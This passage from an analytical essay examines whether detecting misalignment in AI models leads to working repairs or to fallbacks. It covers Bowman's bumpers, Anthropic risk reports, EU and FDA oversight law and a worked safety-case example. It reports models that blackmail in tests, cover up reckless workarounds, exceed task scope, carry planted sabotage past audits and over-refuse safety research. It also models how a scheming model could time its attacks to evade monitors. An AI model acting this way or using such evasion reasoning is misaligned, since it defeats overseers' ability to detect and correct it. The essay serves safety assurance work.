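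A failed repair before release doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. If the detectors were perfect but no repair worked, a developer who followed the rule strictly would keep retraining the model and never release it. The repair premise matters more for safety once people are using the model, because under the strategy the developer then responds to a warning sign by searching for the cause again, which may take months. People remain exposed to the fault during that time unless the developer also restricts or withdraws the model.

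Bowman defends the hypothesis mainly by citing developers' experience. They had released their best models widely without discovering any deep divergence from what they intended. When misalignment did occur, it generally came from understandable mistakes in training, which suggests that developers can correct such mistakes once they find them. In an easy case, they might only have to redesign one reward or remove some badly labelled data. Bowman also expects the first models that can work as human-level researchers to differ from current ones in degree more than in kind, so roughly the same methods should align them.

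The case for detection depends on using about six methods at once. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and out of any internal features researchers can read. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities from a large number of artificial ones. Bowman thinks no model of roughly human ability could do all this.

Later evidence supports parts of this defence. Anthropic's problems with flawed training environments in 2026 were understandable mistakes of the kind Bowman had described. But correcting a fault can take a long time even when developers understand its origin. Anthropic believes that "agentic blackmail", in which Claude threatens someone in a test scenario to achieve a goal, came from pretraining, yet it needed several months to develop its remedies. The essay also offers slim evidence for convergence. Its only example of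 a repair in a commercial model is the reward hacking in Claude 3.7, which Anthropic reduced but did not eliminate.

Bowman acknowledges that the strategy largely gives up on principled arguments that could justify high confidence in a model's safety. Warning signs may be ambiguous, because behavioural tests do not clearly separate mistakes from deliberate misbehaviour. How thoroughly a developer should investigate them depends partly on whether competitors are taking much greater risks. Each round could also be very expensive, in which case the strategy works only if competitors and regulators leave the developer enough time. Bowman expects both parts of the hypothesis to become doubtful for models that reason far better than people. Existing methods would be less likely to produce a clean audit, and a clean audit would be weaker evidence of alignment.

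Some warning signs are also reasons to distrust the detectors. If researchers find that a model has been working out how to evade several of the tests, or that it misbehaves in a honeypot test while its internal features look harmless, the developer should not simply retrain it and run the same tests again. Bowman wants red teams to build misaligned models designed to pass every check. The checks need improvement if any such model passes. Even if none does, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the red team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

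If the process keeps failing in consistent ways, Bowman tells developers to change plans and explain as best they can why alignment does not seem tractable. This prevents endless repetition but leaves open how many failures should trigger the change and what the new plan should be. In the repeated-audit example above, a single failure nearly tripled the chance that a passing model is bad, so developers would do well to set the number of failures before the first audit.

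Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the same premise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, treat it, and then scan the model again to check whether the treatment is working, as doctors do with MRI.

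This argument requires a reliable scan, an effective treatment and a second scan that the treatment has not compromised. Most of Amodei's evidence concerns the scan. In one exercise, for example, several teams found a planted fault, but the exercise did not test whether anyone could then remove it.

To protect the second scan, Amodei argues that developers should be very reluctant to train a model directly on what the scan detects, and should not use the scan too often to guide changes in training. These limits make a false repair less likely but leave open what to do about a fault that ordinary training cannot correct. The scan would still be useful in that case, because the developer could use its result to decide not to release the model.

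### How Anthropic's risk reports use interpretability

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be very low but not completely negligible. They called the result a risk report rather than a safety case because they estimated the existing risk instead of arguing that it met a level set in advance.

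The argument rests mainly on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The first two are arguments from inability, and the third relies on a clean audit. None of them needs a repair. They also don't depend on interpretability, since Anthropic (2025) did not use tools that examine a model's internals "in any significant way" in that audit.

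Monitoring gave some further reassurance. Researchers had hoped to make separate arguments from capability, alignment and control, but Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this approach did not suit present models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. The pilot report instead combines partial evidence of each kind. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any part of this combination could substantially raise the risk.

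Interpretability had a larger role in Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The company cited interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside tests as evidence that the model had no dangerous and coherent aims of its own. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* adds a separate claim that Opus 4.6 could not undermine this assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also treats prior expectations and the alignment assessment as separate claims about sabotage. In these arguments, interpretability helps support a finding of no problem and does not trigger any action.

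The April update on Mythos Preview shows why such a result can't be fully trusted. Anthropic had trained a model to start inserting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the alignment audit did not detect this model. Audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises, although in one of them an automated auditor missed 3 of 10 unusual behaviours. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the sabotage when it occurred, which supports Bowman's case for using several kinds of check.

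Anthropic also used steering to test whether Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Steering is easier to justify as a test than as a repair, because it only has to work during the test and can't harm users. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that hid its aims by behaving well whenever it recognised a test.

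The company concluded that it would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. Redwood Research has questioned that inference, but argues that the quality of current assessments is not yet critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. This is another argument from inability, and like the earlier ones, it will stop holding as models become more capable.

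### When the tests find something

Mythos Preview's audit found that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, such as working around restrictions, and that in rare cases early versions seemed to cover this up. Anthropic therefore needed a repair, and it added training environments that penalised such behaviour. All the severe incidents it observed involved versions from before some of its most effective training changes.

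Anthropic does not train on its audits or monitors, to avoid teaching the model to pass these tests without fixing the underlying problem. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, researchers build a small, separate test that reproduces it, compare possible remedies on that test, and take the training data from a third source. For subtle problems, they apply a remedy only once they are confident that they understand the cause. For example, when Claude was refusing too many requests about AI safety research, researchers traced this to certain stylistic features of the requests and an imbalance between two kinds of training data. They corrected the balance without training the model on any safety research requests.

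The same rule leaves some known problems uncorrected. Anthropic has deliberately not corrected Claude's tendency towards whistleblowing, or taking drastic steps to expose what it believes is wrongdoing, because it has not done the work needed to find the cause. This is defensible because a hasty correction might only hide the behaviour. But in a safety case, detecting whistleblowing does not count as protection against it unless there is a fallback.

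It is also unclear how long the repair of the reckless behaviour lasted. Mythos 5, a later model, still went beyond the intended scope in some runs of the British cybersecurity test. This shows that fixing one model is weak evidence about its successors. The April repair may still have worked, since Mythos 5 is a different model and the test was unusual.

Anthropic expects to respond to incidents after release by reversing the damage, looking for similar cases, adding security measures and changing its training. It used more than a dozen sets of transcripts to test the monitors that would trigger this response. The best version caught 97% of attempts at a hidden task in one benchmark, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic did not measure the response itself, including how well its investigations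 would find effective remedies.

The update also assumes that the monitors will get more than one chance. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably do so again. To support this, it imagines a model with $n$ good opportunities that chooses its rate of attack so as to maximise the chance of attacking exactly once. That rate is $1/n$, and the chance of exactly one attack is

$$P(\text{one attack}) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

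With many opportunities, this approaches 37%. Anthropic concludes that the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

That is correct, but it does not show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. At the chosen rate, the model never attacks in 37% of cases, attacks once in 37% and attacks more than once in 26%. Among the cases with any attack, 58% have only one. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic's other point, that a model would be unlikely to choose its rate so precisely. If the model attacked three times on average, 84% of the cases with any attack would have at least two. Even then, the company must be able to reverse the damage from the first attack, so Anthropic limits the argument to threats it can recover from.

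Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out this chain more explicitly. For harm that the company could reverse, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that the company's monitors would cover many of them and detect at least one, and that the company would then probably prevent the catastrophe. Arguments from detection often leave out this last premise. It covers fallbacks as well as repairs, so Anthropic does not have to know how to correct the model. For unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, the company claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and relies more on such misalignment being rare.

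According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations in the report, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly.

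### Correction and override in law

Basu and colleagues, who ran the triage experiment, argue that laws and official guidance on AI are based on the assumption that people who can see an error inside a model can correct it. They cite the human-oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though neither text contains quite so strong an assumption.

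Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect and address anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Interpretability may help them understand the output.

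The phrase about addressing anomalies gives Basu and colleagues some support, but the specific powers in the article are fallbacks. A nurse who overrules the triage model and calls a patient has fully used those powers, but the model still has the same fault. Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action if a system does not comply with the Act. Depending on the case, this can mean bringing the system into compliance, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it, so this duty does not assume that a repair exists either.

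The concern behind their reading still applies to the override, because a nurse can reverse a wrong answer only after noticing it, and Article 14 sets no success rate for this. A supplier that displays the probe's score next to every answer would still need evidence that nurses make better decisions when they see the score.

These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

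The FDA's guidance is closer to what Basu and colleagues describe, because part of it concerns changes to models. In December 2024, the agency issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer can describe how it intends to modify an AI device, how it will test each modification and what risks the changes might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. As guidance, it makes recommendations and sets no compliance date.

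Such a plan permits repairs, but they may not work, so the manufacturer should test every update and not install one that fails. The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer described beforehand. If the triage model began to miss a kind of overdose that nobody had considered, the manufacturer might have to submit a new application and would need a fallback in the meantime.

Binding US rules put more pressure on manufacturers to find a remedy. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to act on the causes of defects so that they do not recur. That is the strongest support for Basu and colleagues' reading. But the FDA's rules on reporting corrections and removals define "correction" broadly, to include relabelling, inspecting or destroying a device as well as repairing it. A new warning on the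 label could therefore count as a correction of the triage software, although the model would still miss the same hazards.

### The arguments compared

In this table, a repair means a change to the model itself.

| Argument | What detection triggers | Repair assumed? | Fallback stated | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability to cause harm | Nothing, though signs of deliberate underperformance would defeat the argument | No | None needed | Tests of the model's abilities |
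| Control | Blocking the harmful action | No | Controls outside the model | Simulated attacks |
| Grosse's features of high concern | Analysis of the session, then withdrawal | No | Return to a weaker model | Proposed tests on deliberately misaligned models |
| Bowman's bumpers | Search for the cause, then retraining | Yes | Change plans after repeated failures | Audit exercises, experience with released models and one partial repair |
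| Amodei's diagnosis and treatment | Further training, then another scan | Yes | None in the cycle itself | Exercises in finding planted faults |
| Pilot report on Opus 4 (2025) | Investigation by staff | Not for its three main claims | None that those claims depend on | Tests of ability, a behavioural audit and monitoring |
| Update on Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Investigation, security measures and changes to training | Yes, for reckless behaviour | Reversing damage and blocking similar actions | Detailed tests of the monitors, none of the response |
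| Anthropic's risk report (August 2026) | Action to prevent a catastrophe after at least one detected attempt | Not necessarily | Reversing or containing harm | Separate arguments for each link in the chain |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A decision by the person in charge | No | Override the output or stop the system | No set success rate |
| FDA change control plans | An authorised update, if one fits the fault | Permitted but not presumed | Do not install an update that fails its tests | Tests of each update |

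## Counting repair and fallback in a safety case

Suppose a payment company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. A probe reads the agent's activations and flags a tendency to weaken security controls that get in the way of a task. New code waits seven days before it goes live, so a weakened control cannot harm customers until then. The company wants to show that no code that weakens a security control will reach the live system. All the values in its safety case are illustrative.

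### The claims in order

The timetable comes from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a developer has one day to detect a new kind of cyberattack, five days to revise the safety case and one day to take the AI system offline. The payment company uses the middle five days to find the cause, repair the agent and check the repair.

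| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff learn of the tendency within a day | Tests on agents that acquired the tendency in different ways, with the time until a person reads the alert | The tendency appears only in situations outside the tests, or staff dismiss true alerts |
| 2. Engineers find the cause | Changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, and changing other things does not | The suspected layers only carry out a decision made elsewhere |
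| 3. The repair works | Counts of faulty cases corrected and sound cases broken, compared with a random change | The tendency returns in new situations, or the agent has lost useful abilities |
| 4. A final check would expose a false repair | Detectors kept out of the repair catch false repairs that engineers made on purpose | Engineers have already used this check to guide earlier attempts |
| 5. Without a verified repair by day six, staff return to an older agent within a day | Unannounced drills, a named person with authority, and tests of the older agent for the same tendency | The older agent has the same fault, or the manager hesitates |

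The last column lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. The term is central to Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building safety cases. The company must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. Barrett and colleagues explain that until it does, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. An untested fallback therefore undermines the whole case, however good the probe is.

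Outsiders are often better at finding defeaters. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

An outsider might also notice that the table omits the assumption that the seven-day wait protects customers. If the agent can change the live system directly, perhaps with a password it found in a log file, it can cause harm before any of the five steps is complete.

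### The share of faults left uncontained

Let $D$ be the share of faults that the company detects in time. Of those, it truly repairs a share $R$ and falsely repairs a share $S$. The fallback contains a share $F$ of the rest. The share of all faults left uncontained is

$$U = 1 - D[R + (1 - R - S)F]$$

This is one minus the coverage that control engineers calculate, with an added term for false repairs. $R$ depends on claims 2 and 3, and $S$ is large if claim 4 is false. After a false repair, the company never uses the fallback, because it believes the fault is gone.

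The value of 0.24 for $R$ below is the share of missed hazards that the best steering method corrected in the triage experiment (19 of 79). Repairs to a coding agent could work much better or much worse.

| Plan (illustrative values) | $D$ | $R$ | $S$ | $F$ | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with no fallback | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| Repair, then fallback | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.9 | 9% |
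| The same, with false repairs | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 26% |
| Straight to the fallback | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 11% |

In the third plan, the company detects 990 of every 1,000 faults. It repairs about 238 and wrongly believes that it has repaired another 198. The remaining 554 go to the fallback, which contains 499. That leaves 263 faults uncontained, compared with 109 if the company had gone straight to the fallback. Attempting repair has made customers less safe, even though repair often works and the fallback is good.

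Improving the other steps does little to solve this problem. With perfect detection, the third plan would still leave 26% of faults uncontained, and with a perfect fallback, it would leave 21%.

### When to try a repair first

Trying a repair first contains more faults than going straight to the fallback if

$$R + (1 - R - S)F > F$$

Subtracting $F$ from both sides and rearranging gives $R(1 - F) > SF$, or

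$$\frac{S}{R} < \frac{1 - F}{F}$$

With $F = 0.9$, the right-hand side is one ninth, so the company needs more than nine true repairs for every false one. This is because a true repair adds protection only when the fallback would have failed, which happens one time in ten, while a false repair removes protection whenever the fallback would have worked, which happens nine times in ten. The required ratio rises as the fallback improves. If the fallback works half the time, true repairs only have to outnumber false ones, but if it works 99% of the time, the company needs more than 99 true repairs for every false one.

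The rule also implies that the less often a repair works, the larger the share of failed repairs the final check must catch. If the check catches a share $v$ of failed repairs and never rejects a successful one, then $S = (1 - R)(1 - v)$. With $R = 0.24$ and $F = 0.9$, the check has to catch more than 96.5% of failed repairs, but the check in the third plan catches only 74%. If the repair worked 80% of the time, with the same $F$, catching 56% would be enough.

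The company could also keep the fallback in place after an apparently successful repair. As long as the fallback doesn't depend on the detector that the repair silenced, false repairs don't raise the uncontained share, which stays at 9% even with $S = 0.2$. But the company goes without the newer agent's advantages for longer.

Starting the fallback before the repair is a less demanding compromise. The formula still applies if the company later ends the fallback because of a false repair. But engineers no longer have to finish in five days, so they may find the cause more often and check their work more thoroughly.

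### Where the formula can mislead

The formula counts only uncontained faults and ignores the harm done by using the fallback. Let $H$ be the harm from an uncontained fault and $K$ the harm from using the fallback once. For each detected fault, going straight to the fallback does $0.1H + K$ of harm on average. The third plan does $0.256H + 0.56K$, not counting any harm from the repair itself. Trying the repair first therefore does less harm overall if $K$ is more than about 35% of $H$. $K$ could be that large relative to $H$ for a minor fault in an agent that thousands of people rely on, but this is very unlikely for a fault that exposes every customer's bank details.

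British safety regulation sets a stricter standard than breaking even. Feakins and colleagues describe the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, the company should choose the riskier plan only if the fallback costs far more than the break-even amount.

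The probabilities are also hard to estimate. The 19 corrections out of 79 are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 35%, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the result applies to another model. False repairs are even harder to measure. With $R = 0.24$, the rule requires $S$ to be below 2.7%. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need 111 trial repairs in a row without a false one. It would also have to plant the faults itself to know which repairs were real, and planted faults may be easier to repair than natural ones.

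Multiplying the steps' success rates gives an exact overall rate only if the company measures each step on faults that reached it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this point in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* about the sequence of detecting an attack, revising the safety case and taking the system offline. A company may instead test the steps separately, on different faults. Barrett and colleagues add that the steps can share a budget, a team and research findings, so one staff shortage could weaken all of them.

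The correlation between repair failures and fallback failures matters most, because fallback is the backup for repair. Suppose each contains 90% of detected faults when tested alone, and there are no false repairs. If their failures are independent, 1% of detected faults escape both, but if the same faults defeat both, 10% escape. A fault from pretraining could defeat both if it resists fine-tuning and is also present in the older agent used as the fallback.

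A fault that an agent conceals could get past every step, and an average over many faults would not show this. Suppose 95 faults in 100 are ordinary and the company leaves 9% of them uncontained, as in the second plan. The other five belong to agents that recognise tests and hide what they are doing. For these, let $D = 0.3$, $R = 0$, $S = 0.8$ and $F = 0.5$, which leaves 97% uncontained. The average over all 100 faults is only about 13%. If hidden faults are the ones that could cause a catastrophe, the company should report the 97% separately.

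### The dispute over numerical confidence

The numbers so far describe how often faults escape. A safety case can also include a different quantity, the confidence that its claims are true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to the confidence of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts of sun are wrong one time in 20.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how to combine the two:

$$\text{risk} = P_{ok} \times \text{risk}_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) \times \text{risk}_{not\ ok}$$

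Here $P_{ok}$ is the probability that the argument is correct. The company might be 90% sure of its argument that 9% of faults escape, and expect 76% to escape if the argument is wrong. The overall figure is then about 15%, and about half of that comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

The main case against such calculations comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they reviewed 12 methods and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. Researchers had tested only two empirically. One test used 31 master's students, whose judgements of the same argument typically shifted by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a five-point scale when they repeated the assessment. The other was a survey of 21 safety experts, which measured their opinions of a method but not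 its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. They could not construct any for the other three, mostly because they had no worked example to build on. Bloomfield and Rushby retell one case in which a safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. This is as if the payment company learned that the seven-day wait protects nobody and still reported almost the same level of safety.

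Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids such results because reviewers check the logic first. They would reject an argument with such a doubtful hazard list before calculating anything. If they calculated anyway, they would multiply by the confidence in the list, and the result would fall to 0.009%.

This approach handles the arithmetic better than the inputs. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an argument rests on three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the combined confidence ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on how the claims relate. An assessor who misjudges that relationship, or chooses a convenient one, can therefore make a weak case look almost certain. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the values in another example as "plucked from the air", and think the relationships between the numbers often matter more than the numbers themselves.

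High confidence is also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues calculated that their seven-part example needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. They point out that, perversely, a more thorough case tends to get a lower score than a careless one because it contains more claims.

Leaving numbers out also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They give the Challenger space shuttle as an opposite example. Engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

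There is more reason for caution with AI. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* breaks the risk into three probabilities: that a model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. The paper uses these to organise the argument and warns that actual estimates would very likely be miscalibrated. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge that random tests, red-teaming and similar methods give very low confidence because no theory connects their results to behaviour in use.

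This criticism weakens the rule for choosing between repair and fallback less than it weakens the 26% figure. To apply the rule, a developer only needs to know whether true repairs outnumber false ones by a large enough factor. A developer who cannot show that they do has a good reason to go straight to the fallback, even without a reliable estimate of the remaining risk.

Some fallbacks can be justified with almost no probability estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material, which is a stronger argument than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The payment company can make the same kind of argument if it removes the agent's permission to change security settings and verifies that the agent has no other way to change them.

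### When an alarm arrives after release

Suppose the agent has been working for three months when the probe raises its first confirmed alarm. A response team could consult the safety case to decide how to respond. UK AISI describes a similar use, in which a team consults a safety case to decide whether existing safeguards are sufficient after someone posts a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) on social media. This works best if the safety case already specifies what to do after an alarm.

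A confirmed alarm defeats any claim that the agent lacks the tendency it detects, so every claim that depends on that claim loses its support. In the timetable from Barrett and colleagues, the developer then has up to five days to revise the safety case and must take the system offline within a day of finding the top claim false. Including a day for detection, the system can run with the fault for up to a week. If the loss of support itself triggered this fallback, the limit would be two days.

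The stricter rule would cause more needless interruptions, because developers would sometimes withdraw a system that turned out to be safe. The payment company could limit these interruptions by freezing new releases at the first alarm and withdrawing the agent only after someone has confirmed the alarm. Freezing releases for a day or two causes little disruption and stops any weakened control from going live while the alarm is being checked.

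The company also has to revise its estimates, because its release tests missed the fault. Suppose it was 90% sure that those tests catch 99% of faults, and thought there was a 10% chance that they catch only 70%. A miss is 30 times as likely in the second case, so the probability of that case rises from 10% to 77%. The expected detection rate of the tests falls from 96% to 77%, so passing them is weaker evidence that a repaired agent has no faults. The probe detected a real fault, which is modest evidence in its favour.

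Three months of the agent's code are already live, so the seven-day wait no longer protects customers from all of it. The safety case needs a new claim that the company can find and restore every control the agent has weakened. To support this claim, engineers would have to search the old code without relying on the probe, because it may have missed earlier cases. Some kinds of harm cannot be undone even if the search is complete, such as the loss of secret information, an example given by Bloomfield and Rushby.

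A repaired agent is a new model, so much of the old evidence may no longer apply to it. Retraining can change the activations that the probe reads, so engineers have to test the probe again before relying on it. Buhl and colleagues suggest stating in advance which changes require a new safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for extra training that uses up to about a tenth as much computing as pretraining did. That limit suits a case about growing abilities, but it is too loose for repairs. In OpenAI's experiment, 120 examples of secure code were enough to change a model's behaviour on many other topics, so the payment company should review its case after any retraining, however small.

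Someone also has to keep the safety case current between alarms. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, which lists every known hazard and the actions to reduce it, and a named risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI safety cases to need frequent updates and want to automate more of the updating. They took part in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which tools fed new analysis results into a safety case, though some of the tools are still immature. The payment company could update $D$, $F$ and $S$ in this way from its alarm records, drills and trial repairs.

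Such updates cover only hazards that the company already measures. Barrett and colleagues write that a developer monitoring for new kinds of attack has to assess the risk of missing one, but cannot do so convincingly for an attack that nobody has foreseen. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. For the payment company, that could mean rehearsing the fallback with faults that the probe was not designed to find.
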